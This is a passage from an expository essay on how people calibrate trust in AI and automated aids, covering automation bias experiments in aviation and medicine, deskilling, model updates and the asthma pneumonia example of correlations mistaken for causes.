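where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the number of past cases that the person's initial opinion is worth. Someone who starts at 70%, with an opinion worth ten cases, should drop to about 64% after one wrong answer. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would leave them at 67%.

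Biswas and colleagues calculated n from each participant's predictions of how a right or wrong answer would change their belief, so people changed their minds less than their predictions implied. Careless predictions would also make the response look too small, so the true rate may be somewhat above half. Still, an operator who starts with high expectations and learns this slowly will overrate a poor system for quite a while, even if she sees the correct answer after every case.

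### Agreement in place of feedback

Many operators never find out the correct answer. For example, a radiologist may never learn whether a patient had pneumonia if the patient feels better and has no second scan. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues repeated the first without telling students the correct answers. The chatbot's record then made no difference. Students adopted its fifth answer 90% of the time if the chatbot had been right in all four earlier conversations and 89% of the time if it had been wrong in all four.

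In a third experiment, with 420 students, the chatbot tried to talk each student out of the correct answer they had been most confident about. Among those who discussed the questions and received feedback, 67% gave in to a chatbot with a perfect record and 21% to one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students in the second experiment said afterwards that the chatbot that was always wrong had made more mistakes than the one that was always right, but noticing this didn't change what they did.

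An operator without feedback can still compare the machine's answers with her own. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) gives the formula for how often two independent judges agree on a yes-or-no question:

agreement = h × m + (1 − h) × (1 − m),

where h and m are the shares that the human and the machine get right. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* also models a person who simply counts every agreement as a correct answer. If the radiologist is right 80% of the time, she will agree with a machine that is right 90% of the time on 74% of cases, and with one that is right 60% of the time on 56%. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of accuracy, provided the two make their mistakes independently. A machine that makes exactly the same mistakes as she does will agree with her every time and still be right on only 80%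 of cases.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested what happens when a model makes the same mistakes as people do. They asked 301 people to predict whether a participant in a speed-dating event would want to see their date again, and then showed them a model's prediction. People in a pilot study had felt confident about the first 20 cases, and the majority's answer was right in 14 of them. Lu and Yin built three models that were also right in 14 of the 20, but that agreed with the majority in 40%, 70% or 100% of them. The model with full agreement made the same six mistakes as the majority. The model with the least agreement got those six cases right and six others wrong.

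All three models gave identical predictions on ten further cases. People who had used the model with the most agreement were still more willing to replace their own answer with the model's than people who had used the one with the least. They also rated their model as more accurate and more reliable, and followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong. People placed the least trust in the model with the least agreement, although it could have corrected them most often.

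In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin revealed the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, and participants' earlier agreement with the model no longer made a measurable difference to their reliance. They relied more on a model that had been right 80% of the time than on one that had been right 50% of the time. A third experiment suggests that how sure people felt when they agreed with the model also matters. Confident disagreement lowered reliance if people had agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but not if they had agreed with it on cases they felt unsure about.

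Agreement misleads the radiologist most where she and the software share a weakness. If both miss faint shadows behind the heart, each miss counts as another agreement and adds to her trust.

### New tasks, new versions and forecasts

Operators also apply a record to work that it doesn't cover. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues did the three tasks in random order and estimated the assistant's accuracy before each. Those who believed the assistant was 10 points more accurate at the end of one task started the next believing it was about 3 points more accurate. Once the analysis included this belief, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task had no further effect, so people seem to have carried over an impression rather than a count of right answers.

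Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That is too strict for most real systems, because a company that builds a good grammar checker is probably more likely to build a good travel planner too. How much trust should carry over depends on how closely the abilities go together, which users rarely know. A user who started with the photograph questions, where this assistant was right nine times in ten, had reason to expect far too much of it on grammar. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that general-purpose language models encourage such expectations, because one system offers help with everything, which makes it hard to see how much its quality varies from field to field.

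Operators may also trust a system because of a record set by an earlier version. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that an update that makes a system more accurate can make its users less accurate. Operators learn where a system tends to fail and check those cases. An update may remove many of the old errors but add a few in cases that operators have learned to trust.

Suppose the old version of the pneumonia software gets 80 of 100 scans right, and all 20 errors are on scans from the portable machine. The radiologist has learned this, so she checks every portable scan herself and gets them all right. The new version gets 90 of 100 right. Only 2 of its errors are on portable scans, while the other 8 are on ordinary scans that the old version read correctly. If she still checks only the portable scans, she catches 2 errors and misses 8. The software's accuracy has risen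 from 80% to 90%, but the accuracy of the final decisions has fallen from 100% to 92%.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 72 out of 80, or 90%. A manufacturer that announces only the rise in accuracy leaves out the figure the radiologist needs to decide how much of her experience still applies.

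Forecasts raise a different problem, because operators have to act before anyone can check them. Software that has labelled 500 vehicles correctly may then predict that the unit they belong to will attack within two days. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary published by the US Army War College, argues that the usual evidence of reliability helps least with plans, predictions and judgements of an enemy's intentions. An officer can, at least in principle, go and look at a vehicle to check its label. A plan is hard to judge even after the event, because it may have failed despite being the best one available, or succeeded even though it rested on a chance correlation.

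Forecasts can still be scored. Weather services collect thousands of their 70% forecasts to learn whether they are calibrated. But a commander may see only a handful of comparable attacks in a career, and his own response to a warning may change what the enemy does. The 500 correct labels are evidence that the system can find vehicles, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can predict what their crews will do.

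### Whether experience with AI corrects the error

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI are better at judging how far to trust it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into a single index of AI background.

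People with a little background were expected to rely on AI the most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to know its limits. The results matched this expectation. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice rose from 20% at the lowest level of background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest level.

However, these figures don't isolate over-reliance, because they count people who corrected a mistake on good advice together with people who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. The top of the curve also depends on few people. The average index score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. A further analysis gives better evidence that background helps. Among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds,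 the share of changes that replaced a wrong answer with a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

Participants also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. With that description, they followed a human analyst more than an AI, but when told that testing was still under way, they followed the AI more. They thus seem to have given the AI more credit than the analyst before testing was complete, much as Dzindolet and colleagues' account would suggest.

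In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 US military cadets at West Point the same task as in the earlier survey and compared them with 702 of its university-educated participants aged 25 or under. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, against 18.2% for the survey group. Cadets also responded more to evidence of testing, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the survey group made almost no distinction.

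Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference. But the index of AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so general knowledge of AI is probably not the reason. The cadets also did much better during practice, answering 77% correctly against 52%, and the academy surveyed them three years after the public. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of training from other differences between cadets and other students.

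### When an error costs too much trust

High expectations can also produce too little trust, because even a good machine will disappoint someone who expects perfection. In the experiments mentioned earlier, from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for instance about the success of business students. People avoided the model after seeing it perform, and they lost confidence in it faster than in the person after the same mistake. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

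Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) replied with *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people numerical advice on questions such as how popular a song would be, and people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results are compatible, because these participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

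More recent experiments suggest that people can see an AI make errors and still rely on it. In a fourth experiment, with feedback, Jones and colleagues found that people followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time, and that a good record helped the language model more than the human. Biswas and colleagues' participants reacted too little to the assistant's mistakes. The experiments may disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose an operator believes that she is right 72% of the time and the machine 75%. If one error lowers her estimate of the machine to 71%, her belief has barely changed, but in an all-or-nothing choice she will now stop using it.

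People can also rely too little on a machine even when they know how accurate it is. *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) reports that people who used a model to help them tell real faces from generated ones were right only 65% of the time, although they knew the model was right 90% of the time. Accepting its answers would have given them about 90%. Participants also agreed with this model more than with one that was right 60% of the time, even if they were falsely told that the better model was 60% accurate, so they could partly tell a good model from a poor one.

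Kahn and colleagues report an even larger imbalance. Cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but followed wrong advice in 4% and 9% respectively. The 45% is probably too high. The public's figure comes from 1,592 trials, close to the 1,560 easier rounds in which 702 people would have received any AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9). The count therefore seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also note that keeping one's answer may reflect self-confidence rather than distrust.

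### What an accuracy of 83% justifies

Some recent systems have earned a lot of trust on particular tasks. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that Microsoft AI's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. The system and the physicians both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests.

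On cases like these, a physician who always preferred her own diagnosis would be making a serious mistake. Suppose her errors are independent of the system's and the two never give the same wrong diagnosis. They will then disagree on about 70% of cases. When they disagree, the system will be right about 76% of the time and the physician about 9%, and both will be wrong in the rest. She should therefore favour the system's answer unless she has a specific reason to doubt it.

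The 83% is still an average, like the 0.6% in the radiologist's record, so it doesn't show which 17% of cases the system gets wrong. Success on very hard cases also doesn't guarantee near-perfect accuracy on ordinary ones. On more typical emergency cases, the physicians' accuracy rose to 47%, but the system's was 80%. Someone who assumed that the same cases are hard for the system and for people would have expected the system's accuracy to rise too.

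The cases also limit what the figure can show. Journals publish a case when it is instructive and someone has established the diagnosis. Many patients in a clinic have a minor illness or none, and real patients may forget symptoms that a simulated patient would report when asked. A high score on published cases doesn't show how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person with a serious disease. *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju) argues more generally that accuracy measured on one set of data is an unreliable guide to accuracy on different kinds of cases.

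Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* that people's trust depended on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed, and that the observed accuracy could change how much the stated accuracy affected their trust. A physician who sees the diagnostic system succeed on her first 20 patients will probably trust it more. But even if her later patients resemble those 20, the successes only rule out error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence.

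## How trust weakens checking and lets errors through

As her trust in the pneumonia software grows, the radiologist checks its outputs less thoroughly. Working alone, she would compare a suspicious scan with the patient's older ones, look at the side view and read the referral note. When the software has already flagged pneumonia, she may skip some of these steps. Suppose the shadow is an old scar that also appears on last year's scan. If she confirms pneumonia without opening that scan, she makes an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. If the software flags nothing and she overlooks a faint shadow she would have found alone, she makes an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the software did not flag it. Because the absence of a flag is also an output, both errors are forms of over-reliance.

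Automation bias is the tendency behind both errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes its main definition from a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, who described the bias as using automated cues in place of a vigilant search for information. The paper adds the condition that the operator must have had access to evidence against the output. A radiologist with no older scan to open would therefore have made a mistake, but not shown automation bias. Complacency is an overlapping term, used mostly for monitoring. It means that people detect fewer malfunctions when a system runs automatically than when they do the task by hand.

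### Early experiments in simulated cockpits

Researchers first studied these errors in aviation, with aids that were not trained on data. In a 1992 experiment, Mosier and colleagues gave some pilots in a simulator an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of these pilots, 75% shut it down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 participants fly a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, and for others it alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine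 detected far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied, so complacency in this experiment required other work that competed for attention.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates errors of omission from errors of commission. It appears to be the one she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

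Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a warning about modern cockpit design.

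Students with the aid still did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events where the aid was right. On average, each correct prompt led to about 0.13 more correct responses, and each failure led to about 0.52 fewer. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gain would have disappeared once it failed on about 20 events in 100. This calculation weights all events equally, but in a real cockpit one missed engine failure could outweigh many well-handled routine events.

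### Experts and wrong advice

More recent experiments test experts on their own kind of work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with a neural network's estimate on the screen. The estimates, including the real errors among them, came from a working system trained on breast cancer images.

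One common genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the network was wrong and a participant who had been right without it became wrong too. The researchers report this 7% as the rate of automation bias. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct judgement is higher, because the 560 also include cases where the network was right or the participant was wrong from the start. If wrong advice had contradicted a correct estimate in 100 cases, for example, participants would have given way in 38% of them.

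In another 29 cases, a participant moved from the wrong side of the line to the right one when using the network. These changes of side did slightly more harm than good, although the estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with the network, because a pathologist who says 24% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so this variation wasn't measured.

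Participants judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. Harmful changes were equally frequent with and without time pressure, at 19 in 280 estimates in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but 19 cases are too few to rule out chance. The evidence is firmer that participants relied on the network more when hurried. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it. More experienced participants relied on the network less.

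Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found much larger effects in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
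|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The radiologists' unaided accuracy would probably lie between the two columns. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

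*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar role for experience. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

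Experts can also resist advice too much. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, combined four medical studies with, by their count, 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions (the numbers of participants they list for the four studies add up to 314). The clinicians read knee MRI scans, heart traces, spinal X-rays or endoscopy videos. They answered alone, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. For cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the researchers compared how often clinicians gave up the right answer (a) with how often they kept it (b):

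automation bias = a / (N − a) × (N − b) / b,

where N is the number of all decisions. Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions, give up a right answer 20 times after wrong advice and keep it 100 times. The measure is then 20/980 × 900/100 = 0.18. Across the four studies, it was 0.19, so clinicians gave up a right answer roughly once for every five times they kept it.

Campagner and colleagues take a value near or below 1 to mean that there is no significant sign of automation bias. This standard is lenient, because even at 0.19, wrong advice overturned about one right answer in six. The corresponding measure for rejecting right advice was higher, at 2.00, so clinicians who started with a wrong answer kept it about twice as often as they accepted the correction. In the MRI study, this measure reached 6.94 while automation bias was only 0.02, so those radiologists would have gained from following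 the AI's advice more often. But all the clinicians had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and they might have resisted it less if it had come first.

Outside medicine, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had 295 people recruited online judge whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Each face came with a prediction, and half the predictions were wrong. Some participants were told the predictions came from an AI, and others were told they came from people. On average, participants' judgements matched 17.9 of the 40 wrong predictions when the source was said to be an AI and 16.7 when it was said to be people. Overall, the researchers found no significant difference between the two sources.

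A participant whose answer matched the prediction may not have followed it. In earlier research, people without guidance scored 67%, so on these faces they would have matched about 13 of the 40 wrong predictions through their own mistakes. The wrong AI predictions probably added about five errors in 40. Right predictions prevented about as many errors, and participants scored 66% overall.

The rates in these experiments have different denominators, so their sizes do not rank the groups by how gullible they are.

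| Experiment | Cases in the denominator | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Six wrong instructions for each student with the aid | Following the instruction | 65% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | All 560 estimates with AI | Changing from right to wrong with a wrong network | 7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 wrong suggestions for each of 27 radiologists | Any wrong grade | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
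| Campagner and colleagues | Cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | Giving up the right answer | About 17%, estimated from the 0.19 |
| Pearson and colleagues | 40 wrong AI predictions for each participant | Any judgement that matches the prediction | 45% |

### Why a more accurate machine may barely reduce errors

When a machine improves, its operators usually come to trust it more and may check it less. In a simplified calculation,

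final error rate = machine's error rate × (1 − share of errors caught).

Suppose the old version of the pneumonia software is wrong on 5% of scans and the radiologist catches 60% of its errors. A new version is wrong on only 2% of scans, but she now trusts it so much that she catches only 20% of its errors. In 10,000 scans, the software's errors fall from 500 to 200, but the errors that reach patients fall only from 200 to 160.

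If she had kept catching 60%, only 80 would have reached patients. If she stopped checking, all 200 would, as many as with the old version. The calculation leaves out correct outputs that she rejects. She will probably reject fewer of these when she checks less, so her total errors may fall by more than these figures show.

Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose a full check takes two minutes and reveals 60% of the errors. For each error she catches, she spends an average of 67 minutes on checks with the old version and 167 minutes with the new one. In a hospital with too few radiologists, she might help patients more by reading other scans instead. A low rate of caught errors therefore doesn't prove that an operator is biased. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm an error would do and what else she could do with the time.

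### Misplaced trust or saved effort

Researchers disagree about why operators check too little. One explanation is that operators trust the machine more than it deserves, so they see no need for other evidence or give it too little weight. The other is that people save mental effort where they can, and following an automated cue is easier than searching for evidence. An operator can take this shortcut without believing that the machine is better than she is.

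Jovchevski and colleagues use the two accounts to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. An operator with weak bias follows the output without consulting evidence she could easily have seen. An operator with strong bias follows it even after attending to evidence against it. The radiologist who never opens last year's scan shows weak bias. If she opened it, saw the scar and still confirmed pneumonia because the software reported it, she would show strong bias.

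Trust alone doesn't easily explain how the students in Skitka's experiment behaved. On average, they thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Anyone who believed the 81% figure should have expected the aid to miss 19% of events and kept watching the gauges, but the students missed about 40% of the events it failed to announce. They estimated the aid's reliability after the experiment, so they may have trusted it more during the experiment.

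Other evidence points to effort and attention. In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students made more prescribing errors when a computer gave them wrong advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have shown it was wrong. Parasuraman and his co-authors found complacency only when people had other tasks to do. But competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer in X-ray images.

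Trust seems to matter more when the evidence is in plain view. In early work, Skitka and colleagues found that people who believed computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a recommendation that contradicted information in front of them. In a 2000 study, they found only a weak link, and argued that vigilance and effort matter more than such beliefs when information is harder to obtain.

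Jovchevski and colleagues base their case for strong bias partly on a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants studied another player's record in a game and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated themselves when they had no advice, and 44% did when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. These participants had already considered the evidence, so neglecting it doesn't explain the change. But a stranger's next move is hard to predict, and they may reasonably have thought that the AI had information they lacked.

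Jovchevski and his co-authors reply that low confidence does not excuse every case of deference. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy, while an AI system rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system has seen few people with this kind of irregular income, but follows it anyway because it is usually right. The system's limited experience with such applicants is a specific reason to distrust its output, and the officer is wrong to ignore it, however unsure he feels. In most experiments, researchers can't tell whether participants had such a reason.

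The pathology experiment is weaker evidence for strong bias than Jovchevski and colleagues suggest. They argue that participants deferred to the network despite having formed correct judgements of their own. But participants formed those judgements two weeks earlier, a gap the researchers chose to limit what people would carry over from the first round. Many probably didn't remember their first estimate, so they may never have noticed a conflict. Even an operator who looks directly at contrary evidence may not take it in, and we can't tell from her decision alone whether she overlooked or discounted it.

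People's own explanations are also mixed. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why trainee radiologists said they revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the grade, some said the AI drew their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and about as many said they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was greater trust in the AI.

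*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combines the two accounts, describing complacency and automation bias as responses to overtrust in which attention also plays a central role. This fits the evidence better than either account alone. Trust influences where an operator looks, but an operator who doubts the machine may still skip a check if it is tiring or other work is waiting. Because overtrust is not the only cause, telling operators the machine's true error rate may not restore checking. Skitka's students already thought their aid was worse than it was, so a more accurate figure would have given them less reason to check.

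### The Patriot shootdown

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer used criteria that engineers had programmed, not ones it had learned from examples, and the board considered them too broad.

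The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew did not have the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board made a similar point about training and noted that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks.

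Jovchevski and colleagues present this case, along with the shootdown of an American F/A-18 in the same war, as an example of automation bias. They write that the operators followed the computer's classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado did act on a wrong output, but their case less clearly fits the paper's definition, which requires contrary evidence that the operator could reasonably have used. The crew had little such evidence, because they had a minute to decide, no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly and no wider view of the airspace.

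Jovchevski and his co-authors make this distinction when discussing reports that Israeli analysts approved targets from the Lavender military system after only a few seconds. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, wrongful use of the system caused the resulting deaths, rather than automation bias. In the Patriot case too, much of the responsibility lies with those who wrote the criteria, trained the crew and sent the battery into service without all its equipment.

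### Skill loss

Checking helps only if the operator can recognise errors. Suppose the radiologist checks half the software's outputs and recognises 60% of the errors among them. She then catches 30% of all errors. If years of relying on the software reduce her recognition rate to 40%, she will catch only 20% of all errors, even though she checks just as often.

This loss of ability through disuse is called deskilling. Trainees who always work with a system may never develop the skill at all. *Perineural invasion in solid tumors*, a review of cancer that spreads along nerves, warns that pathologists who leave routine searches to AI may become worse at finding subtle cases and therefore at noticing the AI's mistakes. The review does not measure this effect.

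Some direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, so the decline was not due to trainees failing to learn. But the researchers did not assign centres or patients at random, and changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the decline. The study also measured how well doctors found adenomas without AI, which is not quite the same as how well they would notice one that the AI had missed.

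## Mistaking the machine's correlations for causes

An operator can confirm that an output is right and still act on it wrongly. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send him home. Software trained on past patients puts his risk of dying at 5%. That figure may be accurate for patients like him under the treatment they received, but the doctor needs to know his risk under the treatment she chooses.

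### Predicting and intervening

Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of an outcome Y among cases where a feature has the value X. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, P(Y | do(X)), for the chance of Y if someone sets the feature to X. A pattern-recognising system learns P(Y | X), because its training examples record only which values and outcomes occurred together.

In the invented hospital, pneumonia appears in 60% of the scans with the portable machine's marker and 20% of all scans. Printing the marker on every scan would make nobody sicker, so P(pneumonia | do(marker)) would still be 20%. But software that relies only on the marker would give every scan a score of 0.6. Changing a feature can therefore change the score without affecting the disease.

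The two probabilities can even support opposite conclusions. Here are invented figures for 1,000 pneumonia patients whose doctors send most of the severe cases to intensive care.

| | Intensive care | Ordinary care |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 30 of 150 die (20%) | 20 of 50 die (40%) |
| Mild cases | 1 of 50 dies (2%) | 30 of 750 die (4%) |
| All | 31 of 200 die (15.5%) | 50 of 800 die (6.25%) |

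Intensive care halves the risk of death for both severe and mild cases, but patients who receive it die more than twice as often as those who don't, because they are sicker to begin with. A system without data on severity would learn to associate intensive care with a higher risk of death.

To estimate what would happen if everyone received the same care, a statistician weights each level of severity by its share of all patients:

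P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) · P(z),

where z is the severity. This gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6% for intensive care and 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4% = 11.2% for ordinary care. The formula works only if z includes everything that affects both the choice of care and the risk of death, and if the records contain patients of each severity under each kind of care.

### The asthma rule

In the best-known medical example, treatment made a dangerous condition look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk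 of dying.

In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and that care worked well. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the project's doctors suggested a second reason, that people with asthma watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner.

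Suppose that intensive care cuts the risk of death for patients with asthma from 20% to 5%, and that the risk for other patients is 10%. If every asthma patient in the records received intensive care, a model trained on those records will correctly predict a 5% risk for such patients. An operator who takes this to mean that they are less ill than others, and sends them home, raises their risk back to 20%. Out of 1,000 patients with asthma, 200 will die instead of 50.

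The usual tests would not reveal the problem. The test records come from the same hospitals, so 5% of the asthma patients in them died, as the model predicts. The pattern can also hold if some of these patients did not receive intensive care. If a share s of them received it, the death rate in the records is 5% × s + 20% × (1 − s), which is below 10% whenever s is more than two-thirds.

Recording each patient's care as another feature would not solve the problem either. If all the asthma patients received intensive care, the records can't show what happens without it. Researchers would have to withhold intensive care from some of them to find out, and Caruana (2017) points out that collecting such data would be unethical.

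The researchers decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside them, but a simpler system had learned it, so the researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair that rule, but they worried more that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody knew about. For example, if doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

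The possible repairs also had weaknesses. If the asthma feature were deleted, the model would treat these patients like everyone else. With the invented numbers, it would predict a risk of around 10%, half their risk at home. Other features that often accompany asthma, such as wheezing, might also carry part of the old pattern. Relabelling every asthma patient in the training data as having died would confuse needing intensive care with dying.

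The researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see that weight and change it. Logistic regression was much less accurate on one dataset, where it ranked a patient who died above one who survived 77% of the time, compared with 86% for the neural networks.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. It learned the asthma pattern again, and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea had not been measured. Skipping the test would not lower a patient's risk, and the pattern probably arose because doctors don't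 order the test for people who look healthy.

Being able to read a model can lead people to mistake its correlations for causes. In a model built by Caruana and colleagues, the predicted risk of death jumps slightly at about age 67. They suggest that retirement might change how active people are or how soon they see a doctor, but warn that the jump could also come from chance or from other features that vary with age.

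### Shortcuts in medical images

The asthma pattern fails when doctors change the treatment that produced it. A shortcut can fail even if treatment stays the same, for example when the software moves to a hospital that prints its markers differently.

Zech and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* how much a network can gain from such a regularity. They combined X-rays from the NIH, where about 1% of scans had a pneumonia label, with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% did. A network could tell which hospital a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking scans by hospital alone placed a scan with pneumonia above one without it about 86% of the time, counting ties as half.

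A network trained to detect pneumonia on the combined scans scored 93% on new scans from the same two hospitals but only 82% on scans from Indiana University. To test whether the hospitals' different rates of pneumonia mattered, the researchers selected training scans so that the rates were either equal or ten times apart. The tenfold difference improved the network's results at the two original hospitals but not at Indiana.

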